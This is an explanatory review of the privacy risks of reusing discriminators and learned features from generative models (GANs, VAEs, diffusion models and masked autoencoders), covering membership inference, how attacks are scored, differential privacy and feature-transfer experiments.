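# Security risks of reusing discriminators and learned features from unsupervised generative models

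## Generative models, their reusable parts and what an attacker wants

A generative model is one or more neural networks that learn from a collection of examples to produce new examples of the same kind, such as photographs, medical records or passages of text. Much of this training is unsupervised, which means nobody has to label the examples first. To produce convincing new data, a network has to encode a good deal about the structure of its training data. Developers reuse what it has learned by running part of the trained model as a classifier or detector, or by training that part further for another task.

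The reused part retains some information about its training data. Someone who receives it may be able to work out whose records were used in training, recover some of those records, copy the model, or attack systems that others have built on it. Their success depends heavily on which part they hold and what data passed through it during training.

### The generative adversarial network

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks with opposed objectives. The generator, G, turns random noise, z, into a synthetic example. The discriminator, D, takes an example, x, and outputs one number between 0 and 1: an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data rather than from G. One formula covers both:

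min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_real[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real examples in the first term and over random noise in the second. The first term is highest when D scores real examples near 1, and the second is highest when D scores generated examples near 0. Training alternates between one or more steps that adjust D to raise V, each using a batch of real and generated examples, and one step that adjusts G to lower V.

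For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple form:

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

Here p_real(x) is the density of real data around x, and p_gen(x) is the density of the generator's output there. At each x, the discriminator's best output is the number y that maximises p_real(x) log y + p_gen(x) log(1 − y), which is D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)). If real and generated examples arrive in equal numbers, D*(x) is the fraction of those arriving at x that are real. Where real examples are three times as common as generated ones, it equals 0.75. If the generator matches the real distribution perfectly, D* is 1/2 everywhere, and the discriminator does no better than chance.

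The density p_real describes a whole population, so a record's score under the formula does not depend on whether it was in the training set. Actual discriminators, however, train on a finite sample and can overfit, learning the peculiarities of particular records instead of the general pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues gave overfitting as one reason for alternating the steps instead of optimising D to completion on a finite dataset.

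Only the discriminator processes the training records directly. The generator's updates use only noise and the gradient passed back through the discriminator, so anything it encodes about real data comes through that gradient. After training, developers normally discard the discriminator because they need only the generator to produce samples. An outsider can still get the discriminator when developers publish the whole GAN with its source code so that others can fine-tune it, a situation described in *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020).

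### Other generative models, and the features inside them

A variational autoencoder (VAE) joins an encoder, which compresses an input into a short code, to a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and codes that stray from a fixed distribution, usually the normal distribution. The second penalty lets a developer later draw a random code from that distribution and decode it into a new example.

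Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Developers add varying amounts of random noise to training examples and train a network to predict the added noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little of it at each of many steps.

Masked prediction hides part of an input, such as some words of a sentence or patches of an image, and trains a network to fill the gap. Next-token prediction, the basis of large language models, trains a network to predict each fragment of a text from the fragments before it. In VAEs, diffusion models and both kinds of prediction, the network that a developer would want to reuse trains directly on the records, with no discriminator in between, and this matters for privacy.

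As an input passes through any of these networks, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. Features are activations used to describe the input. An encoder, in the general sense, is any network that maps an input to a vector of features, whether it comes from a VAE or a masked model. Good features place similar inputs close together, so two X-rays of the same fracture get similar vectors even though few of their pixels match.

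Researchers use a linear probe to find out what a set of features contains. They freeze the network and train a linear classifier, which can only compute a weighted sum of the features, to predict a label such as a diagnosis. If this simple classifier can predict the label accurately, the features already contained that information in an accessible form. Fine-tuning instead continues training the pretrained network on data for a new task, which changes its weights. The pretrained network is called the upstream model, and the system built on it is called the downstream model.

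### What an attacker may hold

White-box access means having a model's weights, and black-box access means seeing only its outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses a stricter definition in its taxonomy of attacks, where a "white-box" attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It would classify an attacker who has the weights but not the data as "gray-box". The looser definition suits privacy attacks better, because an attacker who already had the training data would not need to infer it.

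| What the attacker holds | What it allows | Data that shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Samples only | Comparing a record with the generator's output | In a GAN, the training records, but only through the discriminator |
| Generator weights | Unlimited samples; a search for the noise that best reproduces a given record | As above |
| Discriminator weights | A real-or-generated score for any record, and the features behind the score | The training records directly, and the generator's samples |
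| An encoder's outputs | A feature vector for any input the attacker sends | The pretraining records directly |
| Encoder weights | Feature vectors, every inner layer, gradients, and further training | The pretraining records directly |
| Only a downstream model | Predictions for the downstream task | The downstream records directly; the upstream records through inherited weights |

Some cases fall between the rows of the table. Chen and colleagues distinguish an attacker who only collects samples from one who also knows the noise that produced each sample. An attacker can know this when a service lets users adjust the noise to steer the output.

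Many attacks need something besides the model, such as reference data, which are records from the same population that the target did not train on (for instance, scans from another hospital). An attacker can use them to see how the target responds to records outside its training set. The attacker can also train a shadow model, an imitation of the target, on records they choose. Because they know which records the shadow model trained on, they can use it to learn how members and non-members differ.

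### What an attacker wants

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to choose between a record from the training set (a member) and a fresh one from the same population. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and has to guess which kind of record it is. Both kinds come from the same distribution, so the attacker can do no better than chance without using the model, as Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023) point out in *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks*.

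The usual example of harm is medical. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) notes that if a hospital trains a model on patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a person's clinical record was in the training set learns that the person very probably has the disease. The first such attack also came out of medicine, and used a dataset's published statistics to infer that it contained a particular genome.

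In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) question how serious this threat is. They argue that an attacker can rarely be certain that a particular person's record was in the training data. Unless the dataset covers an entire population, the matching record may belong to somebody else who shares the attributes the attacker knows, and if it does cover the entire population, membership is no secret. This argument is strong when the attacker knows only a postcode and an age, but much weaker when the attacker holds a whole scan or a genome, because a chance match is then improbable. Jebreel and colleagues also accept that revealing membership in some datasets, such as one on addiction treatment, may itself violate privacy. Their review deals with classifiers that the attacker can only query, whereas an attacker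 who holds a discriminator or an encoder is in a stronger position.

Training-data extraction recovers the training records themselves. The attacker often does this by producing many candidate records and keeping those that a membership inference test marks as training data.

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its outputs to queries. An attacker may want the copy itself, since it saves the cost of training, but NIST observes that extraction is often a step toward other attacks, because the attacker can study the copy's internals.

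An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The change is sometimes too small for a person to notice. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone planted in the model beforehand, which a chosen input pattern triggers. The model works normally when the pattern is absent.

### How to score a membership attack

A membership attack scores each candidate record, and the attacker labels every record that scores above some threshold as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The pairs of rates across all thresholds form the ROC curve, and the area under that curve (AUC) is a common summary of the attack's performance. Another is balanced accuracy,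 the share of correct guesses when half the candidates are members.

Both summaries can mislead. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. They have the same balanced accuracy, but the first does serious harm to the people it identifies, while the second is useless. The same problem occurred in practice when they ran a simple, widely used attack on an image classifier. The attack had a balanced accuracy of 60% but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

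Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate records, of which 1,000 are members. An attack with a true-positive rate of 0.4 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 flags 400 members and 1,800 of the 9,000 non-members. Its precision, the share of flagged records that are members, is 400 out of 2,200, or 18%. Flagging records at random would give 10%. These rates are close to those that Olagoke and colleagues cite for an early attack on a GAN's discriminator. A second attack has a true-positive rate of only 0.05, but a false-positive rate of 0.001. It flags 50 members and 9 non-members, for a precision of 85%. The first attack nevertheless has the higher balanced accuracy, at 60% compared with 52%.

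Precision also depends on how rare members are. Jebreel and colleagues use the general formula, in which p is the share of candidates who are members, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

If only 100 of the 10,000 candidates were members, the precision of the second attack would fall from 85% to about 34%. They call an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95% when 10% of the candidates are members. At a false-positive rate of 0.001, an attack would have to catch about 17% of the members to meet that standard, so the second attack also fails it.

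Since an outsider seldom knows p, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and the whole ROC curve on a logarithmic scale. This has become common practice, but someone cleaning a dataset or enforcing a copyright may care more about missing a member than about a false alarm. For such uses, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) adds the reverse measure, the share of non-members an attack can rule out while still catching, for example, 99.9% of members.

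### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change what a developer releases. Take a randomised procedure M that turns a dataset into an output, such as the weights of a network. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets A and B that differ in a single record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

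A small ε means the output would have been almost equally likely without the record. The δ is a small allowance for failure, which NIST describes as the probability that information leaks by accident.

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) presents the definition as a limit on the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. If S is the set of all outputs that would lead an attacker to say "member", the inequality limits the rates above: true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.001 can identify at most about 0.27% of members. In the example of 10,000 candidates, that is fewer than three correct identifications and nine wrong ones. With ε = 8, the right-hand side is above 1, so the inequality doesn't limit the true-positive rate at that false-positive rate.

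Large values of ε are nevertheless common. NIST reports that the 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61. Real leakage may be far lower than this value allows, because the analysis behind ε usually assumes the worst case. NIST therefore advises developers to run attacks on their own models as well as calculate the bound.

Differential privacy also holds under post-processing, which matters for reused parts. Anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the original records, keeps the same guarantee. If a developer releases an encoder trained with differential privacy, others can fine-tune it on different data, copy it or publish its features without weakening the protection of the original records. The guarantee covers only those records. It does not prevent model extraction, as NIST points out, because it is designed to protect the training data and not the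 model.

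## What a discriminator learns and how it is reused

A GAN's discriminator outputs a single number, but its inner layers compute thousands of others, called features, which can be useful for quite different tasks. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced the practice of keeping a trained discriminator to reuse its features. The paper's design, DCGAN, is now mainly of historical interest because newer encoders give much better features, but it still clearly shows what a network learns from being trained to tell real data from generated data.

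### The DCGAN experiments

DCGAN's generator and discriminator both consist of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. Radford and colleagues trained DCGAN without labels on 32 × 32-pixel crops from ImageNet-1k, a collection of more than a million photographs. They then ran images from another dataset through the discriminator and kept the activations of every convolutional layer instead of the final score.

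Feature maps from different layers differ in size, so the researchers max-pooled each one, dividing it into a 4 × 4 grid and keeping the largest value in each cell. Joining the 16 values from each of the 1,792 maps in all the layers gave 28,672 numbers per image. They then trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries, on these numbers. The discriminator's weights stayed fixed, so the test was a linear probe.

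On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the probe was right 82.8% of the time. The best of three methods based on K-means clustering, an older way of finding recurring patterns in image patches, reached 82.0%. Exemplar CNN, which must learn to tell real images apart because it is trained to recognise heavily altered copies of the same image, reached 84.3%. With only 400 labelled images per class, its lead over DCGAN widened from 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Still, DCGAN had never trained on CIFAR-10, so its features had carried over from one collection of photographs to another.

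Radford and colleagues also tested the features on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) with just 1,000 labelled examples. The probe's test error was 22.48%, slightly below the previous best of 23.56%. When they trained a network of the same architecture from scratch on the 1,000 labels, its validation error was 28.87%, even after trying 64 settings of the training parameters. Test and validation errors aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the benefit came from the unsupervised training and not from the architecture.

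*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* used guided backpropagation, which traces an activation back to the pixels that raised it, to see what individual features responded to. In a DCGAN trained on about three million photographs of bedrooms, some features in the discriminator's last convolutional layer responded to beds and windows, although neither was labelled in the training data. Features in a network with random weights showed no such pattern.

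The generator had learned similar structure. Radford and colleagues drew boxes around 52 windows in 150 generated bedrooms and fitted a simple classifier to find which of the generator's feature maps were active inside them. When they switched off the 200 maps that the classifier associated with windows, the generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put doors or mirrors in their place, though image quality fell somewhat. They also found that arithmetic on the input noise had predictable effects. Subtracting the average noise vector for faces looking one way from the average for faces looking the other way gave a "turn" vector, and adding it to a new noise vector rotated the resulting face. Combining visual concepts gave unstable results with vectors from single images but worked reliably with averages over three images.

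"Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks" addressed memorisation only in the generator. The researchers removed about 275,000 near-duplicate images from the bedroom set, and argued that a generator was unlikely to have memorised examples after one pass through the data at a low learning rate. They did not check the discriminator for memorisation, although it trains directly on the records. Another dataset contained roughly 350,000 faces, collected by searching the web for people's names.

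### Why would telling real from generated separate real images?

These results are odd because the training objective rewards the discriminator for giving every real image a high score, whether it shows a bedroom or a truck, and does not directly reward it for telling the two apart. Springenberg (2015), in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks*, therefore doubted that an ordinary discriminator's features would be good for classification. He argued that nothing restricts how the discriminator does its job, so it will concentrate on whatever the generator still gets wrong. The resulting features need not correspond to any category a person cares about, and in the worst case they just detect noise in the generator's output. He changed the objective so that the discriminator sorts real images into a fixed number of categories, with high certainty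 and in equal proportions, while staying uncertain about generated ones.

Mao, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?*, replied with an argument from linear algebra. They write the discriminator as

D(x) = σ(A f(x))

where f(x) is the feature vector at the last hidden layer, A is a row of weights that turns the vector into one number, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. They then argue that in a successfully trained GAN, D(x) has the same value for every real image. If so, A f(x) must also be constant on real images, and any difference between the feature vectors of two real images must lie in the null space of A, the set of vectors that A turns into zero.

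Suppose the feature vector has two entries and A = (1, 1), so the discriminator adds the entries and applies σ. A photograph of a cat has the features (1.5, 0.5), and a photograph of a truck has (0.5, 1.5). Both sum to 2, so both get a score of σ(2) ≈ 0.88. A generated image with features (−0.5, −0.5) gets σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. The difference between the cat and the truck is (1, −1), which A maps to zero, so it doesn't affect the score. A linear probe with weights (1, −1) can still separate them, giving 1 for the cat and −1 for the truck. But the training objective doesn't encourage this difference. The discriminator would have done equally well if both photographs had the features (1, 1), in which case no probe could tell them apart.

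The null space is also large, because a single output constrains a 512-entry feature vector in only one direction and leaves 511 free. Two records with identical scores may therefore have very different features, so the weights can reveal more to an attacker than the score does.

Mao and colleagues' claim that D is constant on real images rests on the strong assumption that both networks reach their optimum at every step. If a dataset is half cats and half trucks, and the generator currently produces 60% cats and 40% trucks, the formula for the best discriminator gives a cat a score of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.45 and a truck a score of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.56. A generator that fully optimised against these fixed scores would produce only trucks. At the next step, the best discriminator would give trucks a low score, and the generator would switch entirely to cats. This is a form of mode collapse,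 in which a generator produces only a narrow part of the variety in the real data. Mao and colleagues conclude that a GAN can avoid mode collapse only if the ratio of generated to real density, and therefore the score, is the same for all real images.

In actual training, as Goodfellow and colleagues set it up, the generator takes one small step at a time. In the example, it would shift slightly toward trucks, perhaps to 58% cats, and the scores would then move closer together. The difference in scores corrects the generator's proportions. Every real image could have the same score from the start only if the generator already produced cats and trucks in the right ratio, so in practice a discriminator's scores vary across real images, at least until the generator has caught up. They can also vary because the discriminator has overfitted to particular training records, and membership attacks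 on its score exploit this variation.

The null-space argument therefore shows that useful features are possible, but it doesn't explain why they appear. It also covers only the last hidden layer, whereas Radford and colleagues used features from every hidden layer. Mao and colleagues add that the null space is free of noise, because whatever distinguishes real from generated images lies outside it. This claim seems too strong, since the constraint doesn't stop irrelevant variation from ending up there too.

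*Freeze the Discriminator* (Mo, Cho and Shin, 2020) suggests that a discriminator's lower layers learn generic features of images, and its upper layers use them to decide whether an image is real. The discriminator may learn these features because a generator makes different mistakes on cats than on trucks, and a network that can recognise fur and wheels is better able to spot both kinds.

Mao and colleagues also ran an experiment that compares training tasks fairly directly. They trained a GAN with ten generators, a discriminator, and a classifier that had to identify which generator had made a given image. At first the discriminator and the classifier shared all their feature layers. In later runs the two networks shared fewer and fewer layers, so each set of features depended more on its own task. Mao and colleagues then froze the features and trained a new output layer on each set to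 recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. When all the layers were shared, both sets reached about 95.9% accuracy. When none were shared, the classifier's features still gave 95.8%, while the discriminator's fell to 93.1%. On CIFAR-10, where at most two layers were separate, the gap reached 6.6 percentage points.

Even a linear classifier using raw pixels gets around nine in ten MNIST digits right, so 93.1% is not impressive. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative, and it favours Springenberg. Training to distinguish categories, even ones as artificial as "made by generator 4", produced better features than training to tell real images from generated ones, though the features from the real-or-generated task were far from useless.

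### Starting a new GAN from an old one

Besides supplying frozen features, an old discriminator can be the starting point for a new GAN, which helps when the new dataset is too small to train one from scratch. The developer fine-tunes both networks of an existing GAN on the new images. With very few images, the fine-tuned discriminator tends to overfit. Mo and colleagues proposed FreezeD, a simple remedy that keeps the discriminator's lower layers fixed and trains only its upper layers and the generator.

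"Freeze the Discriminator" started from a StyleGAN, a GAN design known for realistic faces, that had been trained on photographs of people, and fine-tuned it on about 100 pictures of one kind of animal at a time. It measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. For dogs, the best FID during training was 64.28 with ordinary fine-tuning and 61.46 with FreezeD. The gap was larger at the end of training, 67.42 against 61.67, because ordinary fine-tuning got worse after its best point and FreezeD hardly did.

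FreezeD is less dependable with a second design, SNGAN-projection, pretrained on ImageNet. It improved the best FID for birds from 32.29 to 26.37. For flower photographs, it improved the best FID from 27.05 to 24.80, but its final FID was 52.92, far worse than the 32.51 from ordinary fine-tuning. Whether FreezeD helped with flowers therefore depended on when training stopped.

A discriminator made this way carries traces of two datasets. Its lower layers are copied exactly from the upstream model, so they encode nothing about the new images, and anyone who receives the new discriminator also receives part of the old one, even if the original developers had no say in the release. The upper layers were trained directly on the new images, and a set of 100 is small enough that overfitting is a serious concern.

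### Scoring anomalies

An anomaly detector trains on normal examples and flags anything that doesn't fit, which is attractive in medicine, where healthy scans are plentiful and labelled examples of rare diseases are not. A discriminator learns to separate real images from generated ones, and gives high scores to the real ones. It has had no training on cases such as a scan of a diseased eye, which is a real image but resembles neither the healthy scans nor the generator's output. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) describes using a discriminator's score to detect anomalies as seemingly logical but flawed.

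Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, avoided the problem by using the discriminator's features and ignoring its verdict. They trained a GAN, which they named AnoGAN, on a million small patches from 270 retinal scans that showed no fluid. To test a new patch x, they searched for the noise z whose generated image G(z) matched it best, using 500 steps of gradient descent. A generator trained only on healthy tissue should reproduce a healthy patch well and a diseased one badly. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of two differences between the patch and its best match:

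A(x) = 0.9 × Σ|x − G(z)| + 0.1 × Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))|

The first sum compares pixels. The second compares features, with f(x) now standing for the activations of an intermediate layer of the discriminator.

Schlegl and colleagues tested AnoGAN on 8,192 patches from 10 healthy cases and 10 with retinal fluid. Scoring patches by the discriminator's output alone gave an AUC of 0.72, while AnoGAN reached 0.89. Replacing the discriminator's features with its output, while keeping the pixel comparison, still gave 0.88. They acknowledged that most of the performance came from the pixel comparison, so the experiment is good evidence against using the discriminator's output alone but only weak evidence that its features help.

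The search made AnoGAN slow. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019), in *f-AnoGAN*, replaced it with an encoder, E, that maps an image to a suitable noise vector in one step. In this version the score is

A(x) = (1/n) ‖x − G(E(x))‖² + (κ/m) ‖f(x) − f(G(E(x)))‖²

where n is the number of pixels, m is the number of features and κ sets the weight of the feature term. The same expression, averaged over normal images, is the loss that trains the encoder. The discriminator therefore contributes twice, first in training the encoder and then every time the detector runs.

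This design is still in use. *AutoQC-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark for automatic quality control in microscopy, includes it among the methods it compares. *Prediction of cardiovascular events after carotid endarterectomy using pathological images* applies it to tissue images, using StyleGAN2 as one of its GANs and taking features from the discriminator's second-to-last layer. In *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026) review its use on retinal scans and note that f-AnoGAN was evaluated on small sections of scans, not the full-width images used in clinics. They find that anomaly detectors in general do well on abnormalities with sharp edges and strong contrast, such as pockets of fluid, but may struggle with subtler ones. They also describe a system by Liu and colleagues that trains an f-AnoGAN-like detector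 and then turns its discriminator into a classifier for retinal disease, which avoids building a separate network.

An anomaly score resembles a membership test. Schlegl and colleagues wrote of AnoGAN that a small score means "a very similar image was already seen during training", by which they meant that the patch looked healthy. But if the GAN has overfitted, a training scan may score lower than an equally healthy scan from someone else, and the detector would then reveal something about who was in the training set. The AUC figures above do not measure this leak, because they compare healthy patches with diseased ones, not members with non-members.

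### Detecting generated images

A trained discriminator's score is poorly suited to detecting fakes. If training succeeds, the score approaches 1/2 for both real and generated images. The discriminator has also trained against only one generator, so it was not trained on the characteristic flaws of others. Its features are more promising, because a developer could freeze them and train a new output layer on images from many sources. Mo and colleagues suggested using a discriminator's features for a universal detector of this kind, but they did not test the idea.

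### Discriminators built on frozen encoders

Developers now often do the reverse, and build a new discriminator on top of an existing encoder. Common choices are DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The discriminator then has the form

D(x) = σ(h(F(x)))

where F is the encoder, whose weights stay frozen, and h is a small network, or head, that trains on the real and generated images. The generator still learns from gradients that pass back through both. This arrangement sidesteps Springenberg's worry, because the features come from the encoder's own training and don't depend on what the generator gets wrong.

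It also changes what the discriminator can reveal. The frozen encoder may leak information about its pretraining data but contains nothing about the new records. Only the head has trained on those, and it is far smaller than a full discriminator. For example, a single linear layer on a 768-entry feature vector has only 769 parameters, including the bias.

A small head can still overfit a small dataset. A linear classifier on 768 features can separate any 769 points into any two groups, unless the points line up in a special way. In principle, then, it could give high scores to 300 patients and low scores to 400 others only because the first group was in the training set. Training does not directly encourage this, since the head only has to separate the patients from a constantly changing supply of generated images. But it can still happen with a frozen encoder, and practical heads are usually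 larger than one linear layer. The encoder is also public, so anyone can download DINOv2 and attach a leaked head to it.

### Who ends up with a discriminator

Developers who want only synthetic data usually discard the discriminator, but all the uses described above require someone to keep it and often to share it.

One way people obtain discriminators is through public checkpoints, the files of trained weights that developers post for others to use. Mo and colleagues took both of their starting models from public code repositories. Their method, FreezeD, keeps the pretrained weights of the discriminator's lower layers, so both downloads must have included the discriminator. One of these discriminators had been trained directly on photographs of human faces, and people could download its weights without carrying out an attack.

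Anomaly detectors also reuse discriminators. The code that Schlegl and colleagues published for f-AnoGAN produces a trained generator and a trained discriminator, and the detector needs the discriminator's features to compute its anomaly score. A hospital that installs such a detector on its own computers therefore holds most of a network trained on data from another hospital's patients. The developer could remove the last layer, which the feature comparison doesn't need, and the hospital would then have the features without the real-or-generated score. If the developer runs the detector as an online service instead, outsiders see only the anomaly score.

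## What encoders, diffusion models and masked models learn and how their features are reused

A GAN's discriminator learns features while being trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. Other generative models have largely replaced it as a source of features. Some include an encoder that learns to represent the data. In others, the network that generates the data must infer what a noisy or incomplete input contains.

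### GANs that include an encoder

The noise vector behind a generated image is a compact description of its content. In DCGAN, for example, adding a fixed vector to the noise turned a face to one side. An ordinary GAN cannot produce such a vector for a real photograph, because its generator only maps noise to images. In *Adversarial Feature Learning*, Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016) added an encoder, E, that learns to map images to noise vectors. They called the design BiGAN, and another group independently proposed the same model as adversarially learned inference (ALI).

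BiGAN's discriminator judges pairs, each made up of an image and a noise vector. In one kind of pair the image is real and the vector comes from the encoder. In the other the vector is random and the image comes from the generator:

min_{G,E} max_D V = E_real[log D(x, E(x))] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z), z))]

E_real and E_noise are averages, as in the original GAN formula, and E(x) is the encoder's output. The encoder never processes the generator's images during training, yet the two networks can fool a perfect discriminator only by becoming each other's inverse. Suppose the encoder maps a photograph of a dog to the vector z₁, but the generator turns z₁ into a cat. The pair (dog, z₁) can then only have come from the encoder, so a perfect discriminator would always identify it. Fooling the discriminator therefore requires G(E(x)) = x for real images and E(G(z)) = z for noise. Donahue and colleagues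 compare z to a label that comes with each image and requires no human annotation, so learning to predict it should produce useful features, much as training on human labels does.

The inversion can fail in several ways. Training may never reach the optimum, and Donahue and colleagues found that the encoder and generator were usually only approximate inverses. *Learning Inverse Mapping by Autoencoder based Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) points out that the generator may also turn different noise vectors into the same image. In that case, no encoder can recover which vector produced it. If the generator never learned to produce some kinds of real image, no vector describes them well.

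*Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning* (Donahue and Simonyan, 2019) scaled up BiGAN with a much stronger generator and larger encoders. A linear probe on BiGAN's features had classified 31.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The best version of the new model, BigBiGAN, reached 61.3%, which matched the best unsupervised methods of 2019. In a smaller version of the model, cutting the generator's capacity to a third lowered the probe's accuracy from 48.1% to 43.6%.

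When Donahue and Simonyan passed a real image through the encoder and then the generator, they often got a different example of the same category, such as a similar dog facing the same way. The encoder may still have kept other information about the image, because a reconstruction contains only what reaches the final vector, z, and what the generator can draw. The probe used features from an earlier layer of the encoder. They published their encoders as well as their generators, so anyone can examine that layer.

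In *GH-Feat*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023) froze a pretrained StyleGAN generator and trained an encoder to find settings for each of the generator's layers that reproduce a given image. With the same encoder architecture, GH-Feat's features scored 51.1% on ImageNet and BigBiGAN's scored 55.4%, but GH-Feat's reconstructions were much closer to the originals, with a mean squared error of 0.078 compared with 0.363.

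Adjusting each layer separately lets the encoder match an image's pixels with settings that the generator would never normally use. To discourage this, Xu and colleagues added a penalty for settings far from the average. On faces, the penalty raised the similarity between the encoder's output and the generator's usual settings from 0.444 to 0.879, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They argued that overfitting to pixels also makes features transfer badly, but their results provide little support for this. The penalty slightly lowered accuracy on digit recognition and face verification, and slightly improved the detection of facial landmarks.

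### Models that fill in missing parts

Language models train by next-token prediction, where a token is a fragment of text. By the chain rule of probability, their predictions together give the probability of the whole text:

log p(x) = Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

To predict that "amoxicillin" is likely to complete the sentence "She is allergic to penicillin, so the doctor did not prescribe…", a model has to encode some grammar, the topic and the fact that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. Training rewards only better predictions, but the network's inner layers come to hold information that other tasks can use.

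Image GPT applied this method to images in 2020 by predicting pixels one after another. *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Image GPT's features were competitive with those of contrastive methods, which train a network to produce similar features for altered copies of one image and different features for different images. Versions of Image GPT that predicted pixels better also had better features. But the model's design ignored the two-dimensional structure of images, which made it inefficient to use.

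Masked autoencoders, introduced around 2022, learn to predict hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. If a hidden patch contains a dog's head, the network can predict it much better by recognising the body and the direction it faces than by blurring the surrounding colours. A masked autoencoder learns only how hidden parts depend on visible ones, so it is poor at generating whole images, and Xiang and colleagues call it "semi-generative". It has a separate encoder, which developers can keep after discarding the part that restores the patches.

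### Reading features from a diffusion model

A diffusion model usually has no encoder that summarises the image. Its denoising network receives an image and returns an array of the same size. Xiang and colleagues showed in 2023 that the layers in between nevertheless contain strong features. To read them, they mixed an image x with random noise ε,

x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

where the noise level t sets the proportions. They ran the denoising network once on x_t, took the activations of one intermediate layer, and averaged each feature map over all its positions to get one number per map. A linear probe then trained on these numbers. Generating an image takes many passes through the network, but reading its features takes only one.

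Most of the networks Xiang and colleagues tested were U-Nets, which shrink the image to a coarse grid in the first half and enlarge it again in the second. The best features for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 came from the middle of the second half. A plausible reason is that the earliest layers still describe small areas of noisy pixels, and the last layers have to produce exact pixel values. The layers in between combine information from across the image and have not yet turned all of it back into detail. The best layer depended on the network and the dataset, so the researchers searched for it by trying many combinations of layer and noise level.

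Small amounts of noise worked best. Heavy noise hides most of the original image, while an image with no noise differs from everything the network trained on and leaves it nothing to remove. Still, *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) got competitive features from a simplified denoising model by giving it clean images and setting its noise-level input low.

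Xiang and colleagues also suggest why denoising should separate categories. The network has to recover the same original from many different noisy copies, so training encourages it to give those copies similar features. Contrastive methods do much the same with cropped and recoloured copies. This explanation fits one of their experiments, in which a model trained with 64 noise levels instead of 1,000 could not generate meaningful images, but the accuracy of a probe on its features fell by less than 3%.

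Models that generated better images usually learned better features too. On CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy was 88.5% with DDPM, an early diffusion model, and 95.9% with EDM, a larger and better-trained one. After fine-tuning, EDM reached 97.2%, slightly above the 96.3% of a standard classifier trained with labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the probe's accuracy was only 50.0%, and fine-tuning raised this to 69.4%, about the same as the standard classifier.

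The probe's accuracy stopped improving sooner than image quality did. For DDPM, accuracy began to decline after about 1,000 passes through the data, while the generated images were still improving. A developer who only wants features could therefore stop training earlier, which would also give the network less opportunity to memorise individual records.

In those experiments, the diffusion model had already trained on CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet images without their labels. The next table is a fairer test of transfer because every network in it trained on ImageNet first and then moved to CIFAR-10. All the results are from before 2025. The DCGAN figure comes from Radford and colleagues, and the others come from Xiang and colleagues.

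| Reused network | Year introduced | Parameters in the reused part | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN discriminator | 2015 | Not given | 82.8% | Not tested |
| SimCLR, a contrastive encoder | 2020 | 24 million | 90.6% | 97.7% |
| Masked autoencoder | 2022 | 86 million | 85.2% | 96.5% |
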